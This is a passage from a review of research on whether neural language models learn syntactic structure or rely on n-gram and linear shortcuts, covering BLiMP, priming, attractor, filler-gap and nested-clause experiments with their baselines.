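The group average of 60.3% for subject-verb agreement therefore combines four sets that bigrams can mostly solve with two where they mislead. Without the four easy sets, GPT-2's score falls from 89% to 76% and the LSTM's from 80% to 70%.

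The second table also shows why we can't infer how a neural network passed a test from a baseline's success on it. Transformer-XL scores about the same as the 5-gram model on adjacent words, but 28 points higher when an adjective intervenes and 46 points higher when a distracting noun does. It therefore has some way of connecting words that are further apart, and it may use the same method on adjacent words instead of relying on neighbouring pairs.

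### Pairs of tests with opposite answers

Some of BLiMP's sets expose a shortcut without a baseline because they require opposite answers. In one set, the grammatical sentence uses "that", as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", and replacing it with "who" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Another set reverses this, with "Nina has learned who most men sound like" as the grammatical sentence. This sentence needs "who" to fill the gap after "like", where the person would normally be mentioned.

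If a model prefers "that" at the same rate whether or not there is a gap, its scores on the two sets will add up to about 100%. The 5-gram model's scores, 83% and 18%, add up to 101%, as expected from a model that cannot detect the gap. GPT-2's scores, 97% and 56%, add up to 153%, so it does respond to the gap, though it is still biased towards "that". Anyone who looked only at the first set would conclude that both models had learned the rule. Warstadt and colleagues use these sets to caution against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single contrast.

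### A priming test that non-syntactic models also passed

Baselines also matter in tests based on priming, the tendency of people who have recently read a sentence structure to expect it again. After sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog", readers are more likely to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) applied this idea to LSTMs in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They reasoned that if examples of a structure make a network assign higher probability to new sentences with the same structure but different words, the network must represent that structure in some form.

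The seven sentence types used nearly the same words. Five contained a relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country" or "The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the beautiful country". The other two joined verb phrases with "and", as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country".

The experiment started with a trained LSTM and continued its training on 20 sentences of one type, a step called adaptation. Prasad and colleagues then measured how far the network's average surprisal had fallen on 50 new sentences of each type. Surprisal falls further for sentences that were more surprising to begin with, so they estimated that relationship by linear regression and removed it:

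adaptation effect = fall in surprisal − β × surprisal before adaptation

Here β is the slope of the regression, and surprisal before adaptation is measured relative to its average. They repeated the procedure with 75 LSTMs of five sizes, trained on 2, 10 or 20 million tokens.

For all seven types, the effect was larger on new sentences of the same type than on sentences of other types. Adapting to one kind of relative clause also helped more with other relative clauses than with coordinated sentences. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the networks tracked abstract properties of sentences. They tried to rule out simpler explanations by using different nouns and verbs for adaptation and testing, and by adding optional adjectives and adverbs to vary word positions.

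Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, thought two simpler explanations remained. First, function words still differed between the types. For example, "that the" is common in clauses like "that the baker baked" but does not occur in clauses like "that baked the cake". Second, the sentences had to make sense, so the words that fitted a given type might resemble each other even when none was repeated. Kodner and Gupta built a baseline for each explanation.

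For the first, they trained 20 n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. They kept the training sets small because an n-gram model gives no extra weight to recent text, and 20 new sentences would hardly change the counts from a large corpus. They then used the original adaptation and test sentences. The adaptation effect was larger within a type than across types for six of the seven types, though for one of the six, a type of coordination, the difference was not statistically significant. The exception was the unreduced passive clause ("that was welcomed by the employee").

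For the second baseline, Kodner and Gupta used the same LSTMs as the original study but scrambled the word order of every adaptation sentence, leaving the test sentences in normal order. The networks could adapt only to the words, and the effect again appeared in six of seven types. This time the exception was a type of coordination. The relative difference was largest for the unreduced passive clause, which had been the exception for the n-gram models.

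### Whether effect size rescues the original claim

Both baselines produced smaller effects than the original experiment with normal sentences, though the effect for scrambled sentences was about ten times as large as that for the n-gram models. Compared with the original LSTMs, the baselines arguably passed the test only weakly. Kodner and Gupta reply that Prasad and colleagues' criterion was whether sentences of the same type benefited more, not how much more. No one had established what size of effect would indicate syntax, so the baseline results would have supported the same conclusion.

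The comparison with n-gram models is also a poor guide to the size of syntax's contribution, because n-gram models and neural networks adapt so differently. The comparison with scrambled sentences is fairer because it uses the same networks, so any extra effect of the normal sentences must come from word order in the adaptation set. But word order includes local sequences such as "that the" as well as phrase structure, so this extra effect is at most an upper limit on what syntax contributed. Kodner and Gupta suspect that local order and similar words together account for the whole original effect. Their baselines failed in complementary ways, which fits that explanation but does not prove it, and they did not test the two factors together.

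If priming measured how well a network represents structure, networks with stronger priming by abstract structure should be better at subject-verb agreement. In the original study, Prasad and colleagues also looked for this relationship and did not find it, which fits poorly with a syntactic interpretation of priming.

Later priming studies have tried to separate the effects of words from those of structure. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) varied word similarity and word repetition separately. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), merely repeating a preposition strongly increased priming in language models, which it does not do in people. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) examined the sentences that three models wrote after an example. Unrelated examples of the "ball to the dog" type led to more sentences of that type than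 no example did, but the increase was not statistically significant when compared with an example of a different structure. For the "dog the ball" type, the increases were slight and none were reliable. Structural priming may therefore be real in these models, but it is weaker and harder to isolate than the 2019 experiment suggested.

### Small models trained on speech to children

A baseline is especially important for small networks, because their scores are closer to it. BabyBERTa is a small transformer that Philip Huebner and colleagues trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They also created Zorro, the child-vocabulary test that Yedetore and colleagues used. Zorro has 23 sets of sentence pairs modelled on BLiMP, and BabyBERTa scores about 79% on it.

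Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one using words and the other using only part-of-speech tags. The tag model learned, for example, how often a plural noun follows an adjective. They also calculated how many pairs at least one of the two models got right, which they call an oracle because it requires knowing in advance which model to trust for each pair.

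| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, tags | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, average | 78.91% | 63.44% | 57.59% | 83.43% |
| Zorro, sets where it beats BabyBERTa | | 8 of 23 | 8 of 23 | 14 of 23 |
| BLiMP, average | 60.72% | 50.72% | 37.93% | 68.32% |
| BLiMP, sets where it beats BabyBERTa | | 18 of 67 | 10 of 67 | 48 of 67 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and 23 of the 67 BLiMP sets. On those sets, BabyBERTa's score is not evidence that it learned anything beyond short sequences of words or word classes.

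The oracle's averages are higher partly because it gets two chances at each pair. Two independent coin tosses would give at least one right answer for 75% of the pairs on average, which is more than the oracle's 68.32% on BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with BabyBERTa is unfair. They use the oracle to show that the two models fail on different pairs, which suggests to them that many errors come from sparse counts or wrong tags rather than from the short window.

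Ties probably lower the tag model's average on BLiMP. The model scores 3% to 8% on several sets that depend on a choice such as "himself" or "herself". Those two words probably have the same tag, so the model would give both sentences the same probability, and a tie counts as wrong. The low scores therefore don't indicate a strong preference for the ungrammatical sentence.

On other sets, BabyBERTa scores well above both 5-gram models. When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, it scores 73% on Zorro and they score 50%. When an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, it scores 90% and they score about 50%. Its average lead over the word model, 15 points on Zorro and 10 on BLiMP, comes from sets like these.

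Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also argue that Zorro is a much easier benchmark than BLiMP, but part of their argument relies on a misattributed score. They report that their word model scored 78.91% on Zorro, compared with about 60% for the original 5-gram model on BLiMP. The 78.91% is actually BabyBERTa's score. The word model scored 63.44%, which is close to the original model's 61.2%. The scores of their simple handwritten rules are better evidence that Zorro is easier.

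### Rules written by hand

An n-gram model is only one kind of model without syntax, so Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote, for each set of sentence pairs, a simple rule that doesn't use phrase structure. For one of Zorro's island sets, the rule chooses the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the". For another set, it chooses the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". For several BLiMP sets about "ever", it chooses the sentence without that word.

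The rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and were right on every pair in 14 of its 23 sets. On BLiMP they averaged 84.35%, higher than the GPT-2 model that Warstadt and colleagues tested. They did worst on sets that require knowledge of particular words. For instance, Zorro's pairs with "himself" and "herself" require knowing which names are usually men's, and the rule "always choose himself" scored 52.75%.

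These results are weaker evidence about neural networks than an n-gram score is. The people who wrote the rules could see the test sentences, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text before it is tested, and nothing in ordinary English would teach it to prefer sentences whose third-last word is "the". A 5-gram model also learns from ordinary text, so its success on a test shows that the statistics of ordinary text are enough to pass. If a hand-written rule passes, the test sentences are too similar to each other, because one accidental feature separates the good ones from the bad.

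However, some linear rules are more plausible because they also usually work in ordinary text. In all six of BLiMP's subject-verb sets, including the two with a distracting noun, the subject is the first noun in the sentence. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would therefore get the pairs right that the 5-gram model gets wrong. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that these two sets show neural networks have learned a long-distance pattern, but not whether the pattern is structural.

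They think it is hard to rule out that networks contain rules like theirs, though they do not claim that networks do. In speech to children, "himself" nearly always follows "he" or a noun for a male person, with no competing noun in the sentence, so a learner that simply matched "himself" to that earlier word would rarely be wrong.

### Sentences from linguists instead of templates

More varied sentences should help if uniform templates are the problem. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a collection of 519 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. Linguists wrote eight plausible sentences of each type, and many native speakers rated how acceptable the sentences were. The researchers arranged them into 2,391 minimal pairs.

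Their baseline was the trigram model from Sprouse and colleagues, which had learned from 100 million words of British English. They scored it in two ways, by log-probability and by the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark for Romanian, gives the definition:

SLOR = (log-probability of the sentence − sum of the log-probabilities of its words taken singly) / number of tokens

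The subtraction removes the penalty for rare words, and the division adjusts for length. With SLOR, the trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a version of the transformer RoBERTa trained on 10 million words. The trigram model was trained on far more text than these networks, so the result does not show that trigrams learn as efficiently. Still, the BabyBERTa models' overall scores on LI-Adger can be explained without syntax, even though the sentences are varied and carefully made.

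Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also measured consistency. People should give similar ratings to the eight sentences of one type, because the sentences share a structure and differ only in their words. After all scores were put on a common scale, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. The trigram model's scores varied by 0.331 with log-probability, which made it the most human-like model, and by 0.599 with SLOR, which made it the least. Because the trigram model can rank first or last depending on the scoring method, this measure is weak evidence of whether a model has human-like grammar.

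### How far transformers exceed the baselines

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that appeared up to July 2025. Transformers averaged 72% on BLiMP in the 25 articles with scores for it. All but eight of the 368 results for individual BLiMP groups were above the baseline, and the best model matched or exceeded human performance in 7 of the 11 groups that the review compares.

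This review uses chance, 50%, as its baseline, which gives an average lead of 22 points. Against the original 5-gram model, which scores 61.2%, the average lead is 11 points and varies a great deal by group. The median transformer scores above 85% in every agreement group, where the 5-gram model scores between 48% and 70%. In argument structure, the median is below 75% and the 5-gram model scores 71.9%, so a typical transformer in the review leads by about three points at most. These medians include small and older models, many of them variants of BERT, so they understate what the best models can do.

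*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tested larger models and included an n-gram baseline for each language. It covers negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or another suitable context. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical and "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Güven and colleagues built 12,866 such pairs from real sentences in 33 languages rather than from templates. They made each sentence ungrammatical, usually by deleting the negation or replacing it with another word.

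They trained a 5-gram model for each language, usually on the equivalent of 1 gigabyte of English text. These models averaged 63.2% accuracy across the languages, while 12 multilingual transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters averaged 92.0%. In English, the 5-gram model scored 62.3% and every transformer scored above 98%.

The baseline's results varied widely between languages, from 32.6% in Norwegian Bokmål to 92.3% in Hungarian, though Hungarian had only 13 pairs. They also depended on how Güven and colleagues made the ungrammatical sentences. In the seven languages where they used both methods, the 5-gram models averaged 71.6% when they replaced the negation or similar word with another word, but only 60.0% when they deleted it. Deletion makes the ungrammatical sentence a word shorter, which tends to raise its probability, so some of the baseline's failures may come from sentence length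 and not from its inability to represent structure. The multilingual transformers' scores differed by only about two points between the two methods.

Güven and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the 5-gram model got them right. The transformers averaged 94.5% on the pairs it got right and 87.7% on the pairs it got wrong. The 5-gram model's result predicted the transformers' failures better than any other factor the researchers examined, including the distance between the negation and the polarity item. Within every family of models, the gap shrank as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 13.1 points for the smallest model (92.5% and 79.4%) to 2.8 points for the largest (98.9% and 96.1%). Based on these results, Güven and colleagues recommend that n-gram baselines become standard for linguistic benchmarks.

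A model that always made the same choice as the 5-gram model would score zero on the pairs the 5-gram model got wrong. The largest Gemma model scored 96.1% on those pairs, so it does not merely reproduce the 5-gram model's choices. It could still use other shortcuts based on word sequences, because it was trained on far more than a gigabyte of text per language and could have learned longer or rarer sequences.

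The gap in the smaller models also does not prove that they rely on n-grams, because pairs that the 5-gram model gets wrong may be harder for any model, including one that uses syntax. For example, the 5-gram model and all the transformers do worse when the polarity item is further from the word that permits it.

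## Test sentences in which local statistics favour the wrong answer

Güven and colleagues found their most informative pairs by running an n-gram model and seeing which ones it got wrong. Researchers can also write such sentences deliberately, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", from *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). The verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", but the nearest noun is "donkey", which would take "plays".

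A test sentence only rules out the shortcuts that fail on it. A network could still get this one right by making the verb agree with the first noun, or because "dogs" and "play" appeared together more often in its training data. Researchers have therefore developed several kinds of test sentence that rule out different ways of getting the right answer without syntax.

### Attractors

When Linzen and colleagues gave their verb-number LSTM every word before the verb, not just the nouns, its error rate was only 0.83%. The rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% in sentences with four attractors.

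The network seems to have used function words such as "that" to identify where clauses began. When a relative clause contained a single attractor, the network made errors in 9.9% of the sentences that had such a word and 25% of those without one, such as "The landmarks this article lists here are".

These results show what an LSTM can learn when it is trained on agreement, but a language model is trained only to predict words. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict words, it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, so the attractors must have biased it toward the wrong verb form. A far larger language model from Google was wrong 28.5% of the time on sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough for a network to learn agreement.

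To control for the many ways Wikipedia sentences differ from each other, Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. They trained a 5-gram model and an LSTM on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. The 5-gram model scored 79% on simple pairs such as "The author laughs/laugh", where the subject is next to the verb. It made errors because many of these noun-verb combinations never occurred in its corpus, and in those cases it chose whichever verb form was more common overall. When a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, it scored about 50%.

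That 50% arises because the templates include every combination of singular and plural, so "near the parents" comes after "The farmer" in one pair and after "The farmers" in another. A model that has backed off to the last few words chooses the same verb form in both pairs and gets one of them right. The 5-gram model scored far below 50% on BLiMP's sets with a distracting noun for the same reason, since that noun always favours the wrong form there.

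The LSTM scored 94% on simple agreement but only 57% across a prepositional phrase ("The farmer near the parents smiles") and 50% across a relative clause ("The author that the ministers like laughs"). People scored 85% on both. The average of 50% looks like guessing, but Marvin and Linzen also give the scores for each combination of singular and plural. From these we can calculate how often the network and the human participants preferred the singular verb, "laughs":

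| Sentence beginning | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | 83% | 96% |
| The authors that the minister likes | 82% | 23% |
| The author that the ministers like | 51% | 90% |
| The authors that the ministers like | 50% | 20% |

Changing the subject from "author" to "authors" shifted the LSTM's preference by one percentage point, while changing "minister likes" to "ministers like" shifted it by 32 points. People responded mostly to the subject. This is close to a direct test of reliance on local statistics, because the words inside the relative clause don't affect the correct form of "laugh". The table doesn't show whether the LSTM was responding to the noun "minister" or the verb "likes", since the two always change together.

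### Nonsense sentences

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) removed such associations by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the network had to choose between "finds" and "find".

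They took sentences in four languages, each with at least three words between the two words that had to agree, and made nine nonsense versions of each. Besides an ordinary 5-gram model, they trained a 5-gram LSTM, which could use only a five-word window. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
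| 5-gram LSTM, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Full LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |

The ordinary 5-gram model did about as well on nonsense sentences as a baseline that always picked the more frequent word form. The full LSTM, trained only to predict words, did much better. Gulordava and colleagues also outperformed the earlier LSTMs on Linzen and colleagues' task, which they attribute to choosing network size and training settings more carefully. The pessimistic conclusion that Linzen and colleagues drew in 2016 was therefore premature.

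The 5-gram LSTM is the more demanding baseline. Like Pereira's class-based bigram model, it can apply what it has learned about one plural noun to another, so it can still predict agreement when the words are chosen at random. When exactly three words separate the agreeing pair, its window contains both. In Hebrew and Russian, the full LSTM scored only about three points higher than the 5-gram LSTM on nonsense sentences, so patterns of word classes within a short window could explain most of the full LSTM's success there. The difference was 16 points in English, but the English test had only 41 original sentences.

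Removing word associations also affected some constructions much more than others. When a clause came between the subject and the verb, the full LSTM's score dropped from 89.6% to 68.7% in English, but only from 93.3% to 92.5% in Italian. The English network may have relied partly on which nouns and verbs make sense together.

### Nouns whose number appears only in pictures

Even nonsense sentences use familiar words. "Honesty insurance" may never appear in a network's training data, but "shuttle is" and "shuttles are" do, and the network may have learned which nouns are plural only from the words around them. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, ruled out this possibility by teaching a model new nouns whose number it could learn only from images.

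The researchers added two words, "wug" and "wugs", to the vocabulary of the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which processes both pictures and text. The model received each word as a single unit, so it could not recognise the plural by its "s". Both words had starting vectors near the average for 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so neither was biased towards singular or plural at the start.

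The training captions used the two words in identical contexts, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". Only the pictures differed, with one imaginary creature for "wug" and two for "wugs". Training adjusted only the model's representations of these two words. For comparison, Studdiford and Misra taught other copies of the words through text that revealed their number, such as "One wug" and "Several wugs". They repeated the training with 50 random starting points in each condition.

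The test had 2,800 sentence pairs, 700 for each number of attractors from zero to three. Both models scored above chance for every number of attractors, whether they had learned the words from pictures or from text. Accuracy fell as attractors were added and was always lower than for familiar nouns. The smaller model averaged 74.4% after learning from the original pictures, 67.4% after learning from pictures of a different creature, and 69.5% after learning from pictures of pink blobs.

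The models could not have learned "wugs are" as a bigram, because the two words never appeared together in the picture condition. The models must have had some general category of plural nouns to which they could add a new member. Studdiford and Misra found further evidence for this: the models' internal representations of the new words had moved towards those of familiar nouns of the same number.

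However, a model could have a category of plural nouns without having learned syntax. It could pass the sentences without attractors by knowing only that plural verbs usually follow plural nouns. That strategy fails on the sentences with attractors, but the subject is always the first noun, so a model could still pass them by making the verb agree with the first noun.

### Four sentences instead of two

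Some of Marvin and Linzen's pairs show the weakness of comparing only two sentences. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, yet their 5-gram model preferred the grammatical version in only 6% of such pairs. They suggest that the model favoured the ungrammatical version because "most students" is more common than "no students". A neural network's score on these pairs would also reflect word frequency, not only grammar.

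A factorial design separates the two by varying two things independently, which takes four sentences. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, used it to study sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". "What" is the filler, and it represents the thing devoured. The gap is the empty place after "devoured", where the object would normally be. Each needs the other, so only the first and last of these sentences are grammatical:

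| | Sentence | Filler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | no | no |
| b | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | yes | no |
| c | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | no | yes |
| d | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | yes | yes |

Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal, S, both on the words just after the gap position and over the rest of the clause. They then calculated how much the effect of the filler depends on whether there is a gap:

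interaction = [S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)]

Suppose "at sunrise" has a surprisal of 10 bits in sentence a, 12 in b, 15 in c and 13 in d. The filler raises the surprisal by 2 bits when there is no gap and lowers it by 2 bits when there is one. The interaction is 2 − (−2) = 4 bits, which is typical for simple sentences like these, according to *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019).

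Word frequency cancels out of this calculation. Suppose "what" adds u bits to the surprisal of later words regardless of what follows, and omitting the object adds v bits regardless of what came before, perhaps because "devoured at" is a rare bigram. If sentence a has a surprisal of s, the other three have s + u, s + v and s + u + v. The filler adds u bits with or without a gap, so the interaction is u − u = 0. It differs from zero only if the filler's effect depends on whether there is a gap.

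Wilcox and colleagues measured an interaction of exactly zero for a 5-gram model at every gap position they tested. The interaction was clearly positive for Google's LSTM and for an LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, whether the missing phrase was a subject, an object or part of a prepositional phrase. Inserting up to 12 more words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken the interaction.

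A network could get these results from a long-distance linear rule such as "after a question word, expect something to be missing". The 2019 study tested this with sentences like "The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot shocked the jury". Here "who" goes with the gap after "shot". It cannot go with a gap after "shocked", because "who" is inside the sentence's subject. When the researchers moved the gap there, the interaction dropped sharply in both LSTMs.

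Distance does not explain the drop. In another experiment, the Google model's interaction did not weaken when up to four extra clauses separated the filler from its gap, as in "I know who the gardener reported the butler said you insulted". The smaller LSTM's interaction weakened with three or four extra clauses. The Google model was therefore sensitive to something about how the clauses were arranged, though it might also have learned that "reported" often introduces another clause while "shot" usually takes an object.

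The interaction can also be positive when a network has learned only half of the relationship. The network might assign high surprisal to a gap without a filler, but not predict a gap after a filler. If S(b) − S(a) is 0 and S(d) − S(c) is −4, the interaction is still 4 bits. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) therefore requires both differences to have the right sign.

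Wilcox and colleagues also tested islands, which should block the link between filler and gap. The interaction between filler and gap shrank inside several kinds of island, but not inside clauses that served as subjects. To check whether islands simply made the LSTMs lose information about earlier words, the researchers compared "The actress said whether they insulted her friends" with the same sentence using "his". The networks still favoured "her", which matches "actress", even though the pronoun was inside the island created by "whether".

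*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that later work extended the basic filler-gap results to transformers, but cautions that surprisal may not directly reflect a network's internal representations. According to Yang and colleagues, pretrained models capture many island effects but miss known exceptions, such as sentences in which one question word goes with two gaps ("What did you file without reading?"). Models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on some islands altogether under stricter tests.

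### Syntactic scores and perplexity

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 test suites, most of them with four versions of each sentence. One suite uses "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb, so "found" surprises them. Two changes should make "found" less surprising:

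- replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which cannot be the main verb here
- adding "who was" before "kicked", which makes the relative clause explicit

Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" should also make less difference when "who was" has made the structure clear than when it is absent. A model gets credit for an item only if all three predictions hold. Across the suites, random answers would score about 25%, and the 5-gram models never scored much higher.

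Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 1 to 42 million words of newspaper text and compared their syntactic scores with their perplexity, where lower means better prediction. Perplexity predicted syntactic scores poorly. On the largest training set, a recurrent neural network grammar, which learns from sentences already divided into phrases, had a worse perplexity than an ordinary LSTM (70 versus 57) but better syntactic scores. Architecture affected these scores more than the amount of text did, at least up to 42 million words.

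When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words instead of word fragments, it still had good perplexity, but its syntactic score fell sharply.

Gulordava and colleagues had found the opposite relationship: their LSTMs with lower perplexity did better on agreement in all four languages. The two findings are compatible because Gulordava and colleagues compared versions of one architecture, while the other finding comes from comparing different architectures. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and nearby words are enough to predict most of them. A network can therefore improve its perplexity by learning more local statistics, without getting better at predicting the few words that depend on structure.

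### Sentences that rule out "agree with the first noun"

The first-noun rule can also pass attractor tests other than the wug sentences. Marvin and Linzen's templates include two kinds of sentence in which another noun comes before the subject (second and third rows of this table). The tested verb is in bold.

| Sentence | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | wrong | right |
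| The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | right | wrong |
| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | right | wrong |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets **holds** are red | wrong | wrong |

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 99% on sentences like the one about the bankers. The first-noun rule would score 50% on them, because the two nouns are both singular or both plural in half of the pairs. Marvin and Linzen rightly conclude that the LSTM was not using this rule.

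But the nearest-noun rule also gets these sentences right, and it fits the LSTM's other scores fairly well. The rule would score 50%, 100% and 100% on the first three types in the table, where the LSTM scored 57%, 99% and 84%. Passing sentences that exclude one linear rule is therefore convincing only if the same network also passes sentences that exclude the other.

Linzen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the LSTM they had trained to predict verb number. After "The toys of the boy", the next verb should be plural, but after "The toys that the boy", it should be singular. They used 80 such beginnings, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. Always agreeing with the first noun would get 60 right, as would always agreeing with the most recent noun. The network got 77 right. It could still have learned one rule for "of" and another for "that", without learning a general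 way to identify the subject. When they tried "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the network wrongly predicted a plural verb.

### Nested clauses

The last sentence in the table is the hardest for a linear rule, because "holds" agrees with the singular "man", while "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) gave four sizes of GPT-2 sentences of this type and a shorter version, "The keys that the man holds are red".

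On the short sentences, the largest GPT-2 was nearly perfect on both verbs. When the two nouns differed in number, the nearest-noun rule would get "are" wrong and the first-noun rule would get "holds" wrong, so the model cannot have applied either rule throughout. When "near the cabinets" was added, all four models fell below chance on "holds" if the first and last nouns were plural and the middle one singular. They remained above chance on "are", even though it is further from its subject.

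Two simple rules would explain much of this. Suppose a model makes each verb agree with the noun directly before it, if there is one, and otherwise with the first noun in the sentence. It would get both verbs right in the short sentences and "are" right in the long ones, but choose "hold" after "cabinets". It should also wrongly choose "holds" in "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", but the GPT-2 models did not fall below chance there. A general preference for plural verbs might explain the difference, since all the models made more errors on singular verbs.

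Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison with people was unfair, because people in such experiments receive instructions and the models had not. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes Lampinen's experiments with two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Given two example sentences in the prompt, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved with eight examples.

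Two examples are too few to teach a model English agreement, so Chinchilla must already have learned most of what it needed. But a model can have an ability and not use it by default, and its default behaviour is what matters for whether it relies on a shortcut. The GPT-2 results measure that behaviour on ordinary sentences. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the examples.

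Researchers also disagree about what Lampinen's results mean. Lappin cites them to support the view that language models outperform people on this kind of task because people have limited memory. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how attractor errors change during training, cites them as evidence that even large models often fail at harder grammatical tasks. It suggests that models may be learning specific rules or increasingly complex heuristics instead of fully general rules. Both readings could be right if success depends on the prompt.

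Deeper nesting caused problems for later models as well. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked 9,720 comprehension questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and half were implausible, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with reasoning versions of each.

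Without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two clauses, but from three onwards the models did better on plausible sentences, by an average of more than nine percentage points with six clauses. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that as nesting deepens, models increasingly guess from what usually happens instead of analysing the sentence's structure. The reasoning versions were more accurate, but their written reasoning still contained such guesses.

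This shortcut relies on meaning rather than n-gram statistics. The comparison is also less controlled than Gulordava and colleagues' test with nonsense sentences, because the plausible and implausible sets use different words. Many implausible sentences contain awkward verb phrases such as "trumpeted at", which might make them harder for reasons other than plausibility.

Stronger models have since done very well on sentences in which both linear rules fail. GPT-5.4 almost always got PoSH-Bench's harder binding pairs right, including some in which the first and nearest nouns both favour the wrong reflexive.

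## Experiments that change the training data

A large language model is trained on so much text that the data may include sentences very similar to any test sentence. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own network on altered text and a matching network on the original text. Any reliable difference between the two networks must come from the alteration.

Changing the training data shows what a network needed to learn something, which is not always what it uses afterwards. If a network handles agreement after training on text without attractors, it did not need attractors to learn agreement, but it could have learned either phrases or a linear rule. Researchers come closer to testing reliance on n-gram statistics when they change how often certain words follow each other in the training text and then check whether the network's predictions for the same test sentence change.

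### Removing direct evidence

Direct evidence for a grammatical pattern consists of sentences that contain it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines indirect evidence as information from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested how well networks learn grammatical patterns from indirect evidence alone. They wrote 15 filters, most of which relied on an automatic parser, and used each one to remove one kind of sentence from a Wikipedia corpus. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of about 67 million parameters on each filtered corpus and on the full one. This produced 160 networks, each trained on 2.4 million sentences.

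The table gives BLiMP accuracy for networks trained on the full corpus and on the filtered one. Rows that cover several BLiMP sets show averages.

| Removed from training | Test example | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstratives directly before the test's nouns | "Carl cures those/that horses" | 86.0 → 83.3 | 87.5 → 85.7 |
| Demonstrative, adjective, noun | "Tracy praises those lucky guys/guy" | 78.2 → 73.9 | 81.3 → 74.9 |
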